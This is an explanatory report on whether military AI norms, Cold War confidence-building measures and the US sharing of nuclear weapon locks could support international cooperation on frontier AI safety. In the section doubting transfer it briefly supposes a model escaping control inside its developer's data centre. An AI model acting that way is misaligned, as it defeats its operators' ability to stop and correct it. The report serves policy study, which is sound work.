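# Can Cooperation Norms from Military AI Support International Cooperation on Advanced AI Safety?

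## Background: military AI norms, civilian AI safety and what transfer means

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces, and governments have negotiated over it for more than a decade. They have held United Nations talks on autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), signed voluntary declarations and argued over which decisions a person must make. Diplomacy over the safety of civilian AI is newer, and it might be able to borrow from the older field instead of starting from nothing. Transfer here means using a norm, procedure or working relationship from one field to support cooperation in another. Whether it can succeed depends on what is transferred, and on whether the conditions that made it useful among armed forces also exist among the companies that build civilian models.

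### Two fields and the line between them

The UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* covers weapons, other means of warfare and "systems that support military operations". Military AI therefore ranges from drones that pick their own targets to programs that sort satellite photographs for analysts. Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Private companies build most of these models, mainly for civilian use.

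Diplomats have deliberately kept military and civilian AI separate. The 2024 resolution excludes civilian AI. A later resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance to the "non-military domain". *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the same split elsewhere. The drafters of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, largely left out how civilian AI could become a weapon because military uses were outside their mandate, and the talks on autonomous weapons covered only military development.

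The question of whether military AI norms can transfer to civilian AI safety has become pressing because, by late 2026, the same families of models were serving both military and civilian users. On August 31, US defence officials announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The rollout gave 3 million military and civilian workers access (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), and within weeks the portal had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Some AI companies now hold military contracts, and in September the United States and China reached an agreement on AI. A flaw in one of these models may now affect both an army and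 the public, and governments that bargain over civilian models are to some extent bargaining over military ones too.

### The vocabulary of cooperation

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". One example is that armies should spare the enemy's medics. States can break a norm without ending it. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the United States, which kept using land mines in South Korea but felt obliged to explain why, as it would not have done if there were no norm against mines. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, point out that norms become legal norms only when states write them into law.

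Arms control is narrower, covering agreements that limit the development, number, deployment or use of weapons, such as the New START treaty, which capped US and Russian nuclear arsenals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes arms control from confidence-building measures, which lower risk through transparency and cooperation rather than agreed limits and reductions. For example, two rivals can warn each other before missile tests without reducing their arsenals.

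Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Inspectors do this openly when they visit civilian nuclear plants under the non-proliferation regime. It can also be done from a distance, as when the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence services to check compliance with the SALT treaties of the 1970s.

### How a norm moves from one field to another

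The most familiar route is precedent, where success in one field makes the next agreement easier. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, calls arms control "path dependent" for this reason. Ancient prohibitions on poison helped lead to modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the campaign against anti-personnel land mines probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible.

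Someone has to argue, though, that a precedent applies to a new case, and the choice of words matters. Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, studied the land mine campaign and used the name "grafting" for the way campaigners attach a new norm to one that people already accept. Finnemore and Sikkink recall that opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while they called it "female circumcision", a name that associated it with a practice many people accept. Calling for "arms control" over civilian AI models could similarly lead governments to think of those models as arsenals. According to Graham, the Pentagon's top AI officer has already answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", which uses the military analogy to invoke rivalry without restraint.

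The value of a precedent also depends on how established the original norm is. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle with three stages. In the first, campaigners called "norm entrepreneurs" persuade some states to adopt a norm. In the second, after a tipping point, other states follow in a "cascade" for the sake of legitimacy, conformity or esteem. In the third, the norm is so widely accepted that people stop debating it. Many norms never reach the tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach twenty states, in 1930, and about forty-eight more adopted it over the next twenty years.

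Some states are critical to a norm, meaning that it cannot achieve its purpose without them, however many other states adopt it. The ban on land mines spread even though the United States stayed out. A norm on advanced AI seems unlikely to do so unless both the United States and China join.

Most military AI norms are still in the first stage of this cycle. Sweijs and Romansky counted at least seven international initiatives devoted to governing military AI, but found little agreement, beyond the duty to respect existing law, that could meaningfully guide what states do. The Cold War practices that military AI diplomacy adopted have a longer record and may be more useful for cooperation on advanced AI safety.

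Another kind of transfer uses a military agreement as a template, with negotiators copying its procedure and applying it to a new subject. Lamberth and Scharre propose using the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 as the model for an agreement on how autonomous ships behave near one another. They choose this proposal partly because few governments would object, so it could build a habit of cooperation before anyone attempts something harder. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars also draw on civilian models, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's climate panel and the physics laboratory CERN, as well as on arms control treaties. A military procedure therefore has to be adaptable and also suit the problem better than the civilian models do.

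Transfer can also happen through people and institutions already used to working together. The classic theory here comes from the political scientist Ernst Haas, who in 1958 tried to explain why European states that had merged their coal and steel markets went on to merge much else. His answer was spillover. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, set out its three forms:

- Functional spillover comes from the task itself. A common market in coal and steel works badly if each country keeps its own transport policy, so governments feel pressure to integrate transport too.
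- Political spillover comes from national elites, who learn to look for joint solutions. Haas had business associations, unions and parties chiefly in mind. His colleague Leon Lindberg stressed the thousands of officials who met in working groups and grew used to one another.
- Cultivated spillover comes from the staff of the common institution, who broker compromises and widen their own mandate as they go.

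Finnemore and Sikkink think confidence-building measures and unofficial "track 2" talks may work in a similar way, by building trust through repeated joint work on technical tasks. If so, officials who have spent years discussing autonomous weapons might find it easier to discuss a dangerous civilian AI model.

In 1961, in *International Integration: The European and the Universal Process*, Haas asked whether techniques developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could be used in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo. In the later encyclopedia article *International Integration*, by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues, he wrote that defence and armaments show less tendency to spill over than common markets do, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to start with military cooperation. He also thought that the process needs open elites with compatible expectations, and that there was "nothing inevitable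 in it". Governments can withdraw from earlier commitments, which Niemann and Schmitter call "spill-back". In the "empty chair" crisis of 1965–66, President de Gaulle of France effectively paralysed the European Community.

For AI, cultivated spillover looks unlikely because no body in military AI diplomacy has powers like those of the European Commission. Functional spillover is more likely than it was. Niemann and Schmitter expect it where governments care about the original goal and cannot reach it without acting in the neighbouring field. An army that runs on adapted commercial models may be in that position, because it can hardly promise that its systems are reliable if nobody has agreed on how to test the underlying models.

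### Three reasons to doubt that military norms will carry over

One objection to transfer is that the risks differ. Military norms deal with escalation, such as a machine misreading a radar track and starting a fight nobody ordered, and with the killing of people protected by the laws of war. The concerns about civilian AI are misuse, accidents and loss of control, in which operators cannot stop a system from acting against their wishes. Boulanin and colleagues give an example of misuse from Slovakia, where a faked recording of a pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud spread just before the 2023 election.

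Military and civilian AI also differ in what would make states keep an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states comply mostly because of reciprocity, the fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. But when a criminal gang misuses a model, or a model escapes control inside its developer's own data centre, no rival state has broken a promise, so the threat of retaliation that supports military norms would be missing. The two areas are still connected, since Boulanin and colleagues also warn that the open release of very capable models could change how countries compete over military AI.

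A second objection is about who has to comply. A government that signs an agreement on military AI can order its own army to obey. Even then, compliance is imperfect. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake, and the mutual restraint on bombing cities soon collapsed. The government does not command the companies that build advanced AI, so it needs domestic law to bind them, and it may know less about their models than they do. Sweijs and Romansky distinguish "big N" norms, which governments promote for states, from "small n" norms, the standards and protocols that non-state actors set. To transfer to advanced AI, a military norm would have to change from a "big N" norm into a "small n" norm. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that self-governance by companies will not be sufficient, and report that the smaller firms they consulted rarely treated dual-use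 risks (the risk that a peaceful product serves harmful ends) as a top priority.

Arms control also depends on what inspectors can see. Cold War treaties often banned or limited whole classes of missiles because the missiles were visible and the warheads inside them were not. Software is much harder to inspect. Lamberth and Scharre note that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one, and that a state could change the code as soon as the inspectors had left. A trained model is even harder to monitor, since anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

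Hidden software is just as much a problem for military AI, which weakens this objection. Training a frontier model also takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can track because they are physical objects. In this respect, a large civilian training run may be easier to monitor than an autonomous drone. This advantage fades once training ends, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it.

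### Telling a transfer from an analogy

Three questions help separate a real transfer from a loose comparison: what people borrowed, what made it work in its first setting, and whether that condition holds for civilian AI.

The middle question is the hardest because a norm can survive for reasons that have little to do with its wording. Sweijs and Romansky list three conditions that help norms spread: key actors can accept them, someone can check compliance, and someone can enforce them. Lamberth and Scharre add clear rules and a small number of necessary parties, and find that it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. They also argue that arms control works best on weapons that are not especially valuable, which is why chemical weapons are widely banned while nuclear weapons, though far more terrible, are not.

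The ban on blinding lasers illustrates these questions. It prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, rather than lasers above a certain power, and it has held. Negotiators could use the same drafting technique to prohibit AI models designed to help build biological weapons. But blinding lasers gave armies little they could not get by other means, and states banned them before armies depended on them. Advanced AI is valuable, armed forces already use it, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose on which to base a ban.

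## Confidence-building measures proposed for military AI and applied to foundation models

Confidence-building measures don't ban any technology, so they avoid the problem of finding a purpose to ban. Proposals for AI repeatedly cite one precedent, the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to stop their navies from provoking each other.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

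During the 1960s, American and Soviet crews regularly harassed one another at sea. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes low passes by aircraft, mock attacks and "shouldering", in which one ship deliberately bumps another. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another close pass by the carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. Someone could have mistaken a stunt like this for the start of a war. The United States had proposed talks two months before the crash, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970.

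The resulting rules are specific enough for an officer on the bridge to apply. As the Federation of American Scientists summarises them, a ship watching another must keep a safe distance. Ships may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's vessels or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics overhead. Crews use accepted international signals when manoeuvring near one another and warn nearby vessels when submarines are exercising. A navy planning something that could endanger ships or aircraft normally gives three to five days' notice. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships. According to the encyclopedia article *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the rules excluded encounters between submarines at American insistence.

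Complaints go through naval attachés, the officers whom each navy posts to the other's capital, and delegations meet once a year to review what happened. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts how this arrangement nearly broke down in 1980. The Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan, and in April the United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, a landing ship sent to observe an exercise in the Barents Sea. After two more violations, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach and demand to renegotiate, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow, where their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not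 invaded Afghanistan, but they declined the usual lavish outings.

The effect of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement is hard to measure. Pedrozo, citing retired admiral Eric McVadon, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. But the two governments signed the agreement at a summit that also produced limits on nuclear arms, when relations were already improving, so the agreement may not have caused the drop. John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down", but he was Secretary of the US Navy at the time and therefore not an independent source.

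Episodes from tense periods are more convincing. During the Yom Kippur War of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships deployed to the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo records no serious incident between them. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and its navy then interfered with American and Japanese recovery operations. The United States protested using the method the agreement prescribes. According to Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out," and the Soviets stopped (Naval Historical Foundation, *Trust Began with a Lie*, 2016).

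The setting explains much of this record. Both navies were under orders, and violations happened in front of witnesses. Each side also had something to trade. Lehman said the Soviets dropped practices the Americans had raised at the annual meeting, and the Americans changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Pedrozo adds that both countries wanted free access to the oceans, and that the Soviet Navy gained prestige from a direct relationship with the U.S. Navy.

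The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union* lists similar agreements that other NATO members, including Greece, Portugal and Turkey, made with Moscow. Pedrozo opposed such an agreement with China, partly because civilian agencies carried out most of the interference with American ships and aircraft off China between 2005 and 2009. In March 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag a cable that the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable was towing. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have bound the cargo ships.

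### Adapting the idea to military AI

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, used this Cold War history to ask how rivals might manage the risks of military AI. They concluded that the old measures are unlikely to succeed today unless governments adapt them. Until armies have fought with a new technology, states cannot be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of war. The negotiators of 1972 could learn from years of near misses, but with AI, states would have to learn some of those lessons through dialogue before incidents happen.

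Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed specific measures in a 2021 report for the think tank CNAS. The one closest to the naval precedent is an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Governments would agree on how their autonomous aircraft and ships behave near other forces, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult through military channels when something goes wrong. The agreement is meant to reduce doubt about intent, because if an autonomous vessel opens fire, the other side cannot tell whether a government ordered the attack or a program malfunctioned.

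Maritime prize law is an older parallel. European states developed it to govern warships and privateers that spent long periods out of contact with home. It specified which ships captains could attack, how they had to identify themselves and what they had to do with captured crews. An autonomous vessel that has lost its communications link is in a similar position, because its commanders cannot recall it.

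Rivals can observe how an autonomous ship behaves but not the code that controls it. Horowitz and Scharre therefore favour rules about behaviour, preferably ones that each country would follow out of self-interest. For example, a country could announce that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon. If every country did the same, none would have a reason to shoot first. But such rules can fail when obeying them is dangerous. Prize law required submarines to surface, which exposed them to attack, and during the First World War the rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare.

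Horowitz and Scharre also propose that militaries mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, and keep them out of some disputed areas. Marking would help only if nobody gained by lying. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but their incidents continued, so good written rules evidently did not reproduce what the Soviet and American navies had.

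Their proposals on testing are closer to civilian AI safety. Competition may tempt militaries to field AI systems before testing them properly, especially if each suspects the others of doing so. A government could ease that suspicion by publishing how it tests its systems, without revealing what a particular weapon can do. The United States similarly promotes legal reviews of weapons abroad but keeps its individual reviews to itself. Governments could then agree on testing standards or support joint civilian research on AI safety. But better testing would also give an adversary more effective weapons, and Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether a reliable or an unreliable enemy system is more dangerous. That trade-off should be easier to accept for a civilian model whose failure would mainly help criminals, since no government gains from that failure.

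Early work on an autonomous incidents agreement was modest. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible, and a workshop that brought AI companies together with governments and militaries. One participant guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than on all previous days combined. CNAS later published *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report on uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific.

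Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is about what a larger group of states could accept. It covers any use of AI that bears on international security, including civilian uses. Puscas sorts existing measures into steps to take, which provide transparency or cooperation, and steps to avoid, which constrain what states do. States have agreed on constraints less often in multilateral talks than in bilateral or regional ones, so her suggestions for AI are mild: common definitions of safety, exchanges of military doctrine, published testing practices, an incident database, and a UN expert group to develop further measures.

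Her comparison with other fields is less encouraging. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to file declarations about their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, but few do so consistently. Some file incorrect information because their agencies failed to coordinate, and these honest mistakes can create the suspicion that the declarations are meant to remove. In outer space, governments made slow progress, so commercial operators, who had investments to protect, defined their own best practices. Since companies also build most advanced AI, space may be the closer parallel. It is also encouraging that states agreed on measures for space without defining a space weapon, since they have no agreed definition of AI either.

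In May 2024, UNIDIR discussed these ideas with delegates from every UN regional group. They liked the flexibility of confidence-building measures, but some feared that talk of risk would draw attention away from the benefits of AI. Others wanted help for countries that do not develop AI, or warned that without global norms malicious actors would "move to other countries that do not have constraints". One view was that traditional approaches would not be enough for a dual-use technology, and that industry had to take part.

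### The 2023 workshop on foundation models

Industry had already taken part in a workshop hosted by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the workshop's proceedings, also lists contributors from Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The workshop covered foundation models, which include frontier models. Developers train foundation models on vast amounts of data and can then adapt them to many tasks. Some of the proposed measures come directly from the Cold War, and others were already common practice in the software industry.

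Hotlines are the most traditional of these measures, dating back to the US-Soviet line of 1963. In an AI crisis, a call could establish who or what had caused an escalation. It could also establish whether a leader's apparent order was genuine, unlike the fake video of March 2022 that showed President Zelenskyy of Ukraine telling his soldiers to surrender. Only governments can run such a line, and they have to be willing to answer it. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary. The main attempt to build a channel for AI incidents is between the United States and China, which reached an agreement on AI in September 2026.

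Incident sharing is meant to help others learn how models fail. Developers usually hold this information, so they would have to report it, perhaps to an international body like the emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. The participants could not settle what counts as an incident. Discovering that a model can design a toxin differs from someone using a working model to spread disinformation. It was also unclear why a company would report its own failures, or how it could do so without exposing users' data and trade secrets. Public incident databases existed by April 2023, but they consisted mainly of journalists' investigations. New laws have since given some companies a reason to report. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and a California law with a similar duty took effect in January 2026. However,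 these reports go to a company's regulators, so a rival government learns of them only if someone passes them on.

System cards, and the similar model cards and transparency reports, are more established. In a system card, a developer describes what a model is for, where it fails and what happened when testers tried to misuse it. The cards reduce uncertainty about capabilities without giving outsiders the model. By 2026 leading American developers routinely published them with major releases. But outsiders struggle to check the cards' claims. Shoker and colleagues note that cards often describe the base model, while the public can use only a version with further safety training. A military rival would also have reasons to exaggerate or conceal its model's abilities.

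Provenance tools and watermarks are meant to show where content came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, sets standards for attaching a cryptographic record of a file's origin and edits. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model adds to its output. Users can easily remove some watermarks by paraphrasing a text or compressing an image. Developers have to build these tools into their systems, and small developers may lack the money. Governments could at least commit to using the tools in their own diplomacy, but some may prefer content that nobody can trace to them. Adoption has come mostly through consumer protection. China, for instance, has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

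In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model do harm so that its developer can learn what it is capable of. Joint red teaming would give companies and governments common evidence about the dangers. Several developers opened their models to attendees at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, with White House support. In table-top exercises, officials or outside experts talk through an invented crisis, which reduces uncertainty about how the other side would react in an emergency. The workshop's example was Locked Shields, a cyber exercise run by a NATO centre, which drew more than two thousand experts from thirty-two countries in 2022. Its organisers could add foundation models to the scenarios. Even a simulation can be difficult to organise between states that distrust each other.

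Shared datasets and evaluations would help developers learn whether their models reliably refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about chemical weapons. Small companies would benefit most, since they cannot afford large teams of outside experts. But United States export law restricts sharing some weapons-related knowledge with foreigners, so many developers test only on information outside those controls. Refusals also cover only dangers that someone has already identified. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from their own safety tests of each other's models, which shows that direct competitors can test each other's models, although both are American companies under the same law.

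The measures have progressed most where a company could adopt them alone or a regulator could require them. Shoker and colleagues expected some of this, noting that several were already developing as consumer protections. Such protections may make models safer, but they build confidence between rival states only if those states can see and believe the results.

### Whether the measures can work for software

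The 1972 agreement governed ships and aircraft that met in the open. A foundation model can be used in thousands of offices at once, and some image generators run on a phone. If an intelligence agency misuses a model, no foreign officer is there to see it. The victim may see only the effects and must work out whether a state, a company or a criminal was responsible. The cargo ships Pedrozo discusses raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Horowitz and Scharre's point that rivals can judge a drone's behaviour without reading its code does not extend to a model that summarises reports inside a ministry.

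The main reply is that confidence-building measures require little to start. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024), an article in the security publication Lawfare, points out that these measures have no legal force and that a government can withdraw from them in protest. Countries that would never sign a treaty can therefore try them. The measures also don't depend on inspectors. Developers can describe how a model behaves without revealing how they built it, and the 2023 workshop found that commercial labs were often willing to publish safety research while keeping their work on performance private.

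Rivals might join confidence-building measures for AI, but it is less clear why they would report honestly. The Soviet and American navies did without inspectors because each could see the other's violations and raise them at the next meeting. Voluntary reports about software look more like the biological weapons declarations, which other treaty members have little means of checking. One partial substitute for inspection is for a foreign government to question a publicly released model and compare its answers with the developer's claims. It could not do this with a model that a company keeps for internal use or adapts for an army.

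The annual naval reviews also brought together people responsible for the ships being discussed. A diplomat discussing foundation models, however, may not know what companies in their own country have built, which the workshop identified as an obstacle to giving any assurance. Companies would therefore need to take part in the discussions.

The Lawfare article proposes a data exchange that would address part of this problem. The precedent is the missile launch notices that Russia kept sending through the nuclear risk reduction centres after it invaded Ukraine. For AI, governments would exchange the results of red teaming and of evaluations, which are standard tests of a model's capabilities and safety. They could also hold private exercises in which each side watches a model respond under controlled conditions. If trust grew, they could share the testers' prompts. In a crisis, a government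 that had already disclosed a flaw might be more believable when it blamed an incident on that flaw and denied hostile intent.

Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that testers see only part of what a large model can do, and that states will take part only if they interpret the risks in the same way. They hope that sharing results would help states reach a common interpretation, even if the evidence showed some fears to be exaggerated. They suggest starting with the countries that had signed the US-led political declaration on military AI, with government AI safety institutes contributing their testing experience. China had responded to the declaration with its own initiative, so the exchange would begin without the United States' main rival, whereas adversaries exchanged missile notices from the start.

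## Nuclear safety technology shared between rivals

In the early 1960s the United States described the permissive action link (PAL) to the Soviet Union. A PAL is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code, so the device could make Soviet weapons safer. Sharing this information was more unusual than notifying a rival of a missile launch, which only gives information about a single event. People who want rivals to cooperate on AI safety cite PALs as a precedent because the United States served its own interest by helping an enemy.

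### A lock built for allies

The United States built permissive action links (PALs) because it did not fully trust its allies. *Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) explains that in the 1950s Washington feared a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe, but political constraints kept it from stationing a large enough army there. It relied instead on nuclear weapons, including artillery shells and land mines, and stored many of them in allied countries. By law only the president could authorise their use, but Congress doubted the law was enough and pressed for tighter control.

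On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy decided to buy locks for nuclear weapons. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) covers all nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. In a declassified passage that Bellovin quotes, an official predicted that the locks would protect against "individual psychotics" and deter troops from using the weapons without permission during a crisis.

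The exact design of permissive action links (PALs) is still secret. Bellovin infers from published work on weapon safety that a PAL interrupts the high-voltage supply to the detonators, and that a tamper-resistant skin stops anyone from wiring around it. Early models were electromechanical, and someone with enough skill could bypass them. Newer ones contain a microprocessor. Recent codes have six or twelve digits, and a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong entries.

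PALs guard against deliberate misuse, while other features guard against accidents. A "one-point safe" warhead, for example, produces no significant nuclear yield if its explosive goes off at a single point. That property depends on the warhead's design, so it is hard to explain without discussing the design. The basic idea of a PAL is easier to explain separately from the weapon it locks.

A state might want its enemy to have permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks on nuclear weapons, because deterrence works poorly against unauthorised launches. A Soviet missile fired by a rogue officer would have killed as many Americans as one fired on Moscow's orders, but the threat of retaliation was meant to deter Soviet leaders. PALs would have given those leaders more control over their weapons without making a deliberate attack more destructive.

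Having the technology did not guarantee that anyone would use it well. American generals resented the suggestion that their troops were untrustworthy and feared the locks would fail in wartime. According to Bellovin, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PALs in 1974, and the launch code for strategic missiles in the United States was 00000000.

### Help given and help refused

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs) with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bellovin writes that the United States offered the technology in 1971 and the Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". To prevent unauthorised use, the Soviets divided control of the weapons between the military, the KGB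 and a political officer. The two accounts are compatible if the Americans explained the idea in the 1960s and offered more detailed help in 1971.

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that Harold Agnew, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. He brought home a Chinese request for help with PALs, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument was debatable, because the treaty forbids nuclear states to transfer weapons or control over them, and to help countries without nuclear weapons acquire them. Sharing PALs would not have transferred a weapon, and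 China had already tested its first bomb in 1964.

Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried again in the 1990s. He and his colleagues had concluded that China kept its warheads safe mainly through careful handling. The warheads were apparently not one-point safe, so an accident or a terrorist attack could have been far worse. They also suspected that Russia had by then helped China with PALs. In 1994 the US government approved an exchange between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories. Hecker wanted it to include weapons safety, but the State Department restricted it to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised it. The most important result was a joint demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of ways to guard and account for nuclear materials.

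The exchange collapsed in 1999 after the Cox Report, from a US House committee, accused China of stealing warhead designs. Hecker argues that Americans overestimate how much China's nuclear programme owes to theft, although he helped create the exchange, so he is not neutral. His own account also contains some evidence for sceptics. Chinese scientists told him in October 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. During that visit, without his knowledge, China conducted a test that the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang later linked to more advanced warheads. A country can want both safer and better weapons, and outsiders may not be able to tell which purpose a test serves.

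Russia received much more help. When the Soviet Union broke up, the United States feared that Soviet nuclear weapons, materials and experts would end up in the wrong hands. It paid for better security through the Nunn-Lugar programme, and American weapons laboratories worked directly with Russian ones.

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to share permissive action links (PALs), which lock a weapon against unauthorised use, with Pakistan and decided against it, according to a New York Times report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). The Center for American Progress describes a secret programme, reportedly worth $100 million, that supplied intrusion detectors, fencing, helicopters and night vision goggles instead. Pakistan was cautious too. In Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), its Foreign Office objected to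 the New York Times report and said that Pakistan's "red lines" on such cooperation had always been clear. A foreign lock could contain a hidden way to disable the weapon, which is one reason for a recipient to be careful.

### Why some safety technology is easier to share

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared these American decisions about the Soviet Union, China, Russia and Pakistan in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Bucknall and colleagues use his study to explain the Soviet case. Both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

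More complex technology is harder to share because it depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that experts learn through practice and cannot fully write down. Engineers who want to build an electronic lock into a warhead may need to discuss the warhead's wiring and how its parts fit together. They would also have to visit laboratories and work alongside people who have done it before. These exchanges risk exposing the donor's own designs and weaknesses in the recipient's arsenal. Ding therefore argues that sharing complex technology depends on trust between the two countries' scientists as well as on what their governments want.

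The later cases broadly fit this explanation. American help to China and Pakistan stayed mostly outside the warhead and consisted of fences, detectors and systems for tracking nuclear material. Los Alamos scientists had far more freedom to work with Russian scientists than with Chinese ones, and Hecker complains that close supervision made them lose the ties they had built with China's weapons scientists. But politics could explain much of this pattern, because Washington suspected China of espionage in the 1990s and had a pressing reason to help Russia. The study also covers only one donor, the United States, and in its most famous success the Soviet Union may not have needed the idea it was given.

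The distinction between simple and complex technology suggests that rivals could share a short AI safety rule or a standard test fairly easily. Teaching another country's engineers how to make a frontier model reliable would probably require the prolonged contact that made governments nervous about sharing warhead safety technology. But AI researchers publish much of their safety work, so a rival can often learn the basic idea without any agreement.

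### The scientists who carried the ideas

Much of this cooperation began with scientists who knew one another. Since 1957 the Pugwash conferences have brought together scientists and public figures from opposing countries for unofficial talks on reducing the risk of war. Jerome Wiesner, whose memorandum Kennedy attached to his order on PALs, had attended a Pugwash meeting in Moscow in 1960. In Beijing in 1994, Hecker met Du Xiangwan, a senior figure in China's weapons programme who had represented his country at later Pugwash seminars and knew several leading American arms control experts. Du told him that China would sign the treaty banning nuclear tests after carrying out a few more, and China signed it in 1996.

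Before Hecker's visit in October 1994, the physicist Yang Fujia, who had arranged many of the earlier visits, advised him to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". A scientist could deal directly with the weapons laboratory, but an official would have to go through the military authorities in Beijing. Scientists could therefore informally start discussions that governments were not ready to have, but they could do little about them without their governments' permission.

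Emanuel Adler's 1992 article on the origins of nuclear arms control explains how such experts could influence policy. Adler calls them an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how a problem works, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want to promote. In the late 1950s, a group of American scientists and strategists came to believe that two enemies could cooperate to avoid a nuclear war that neither wanted. Some of them advised the Kennedy administration, and their ideas also spread to Soviet experts. Adler traces the influence of those ideas on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which both countries agreed to limit their defences against missiles. But politicians had to adopt the ideas before they could become policy, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to want a treaty.

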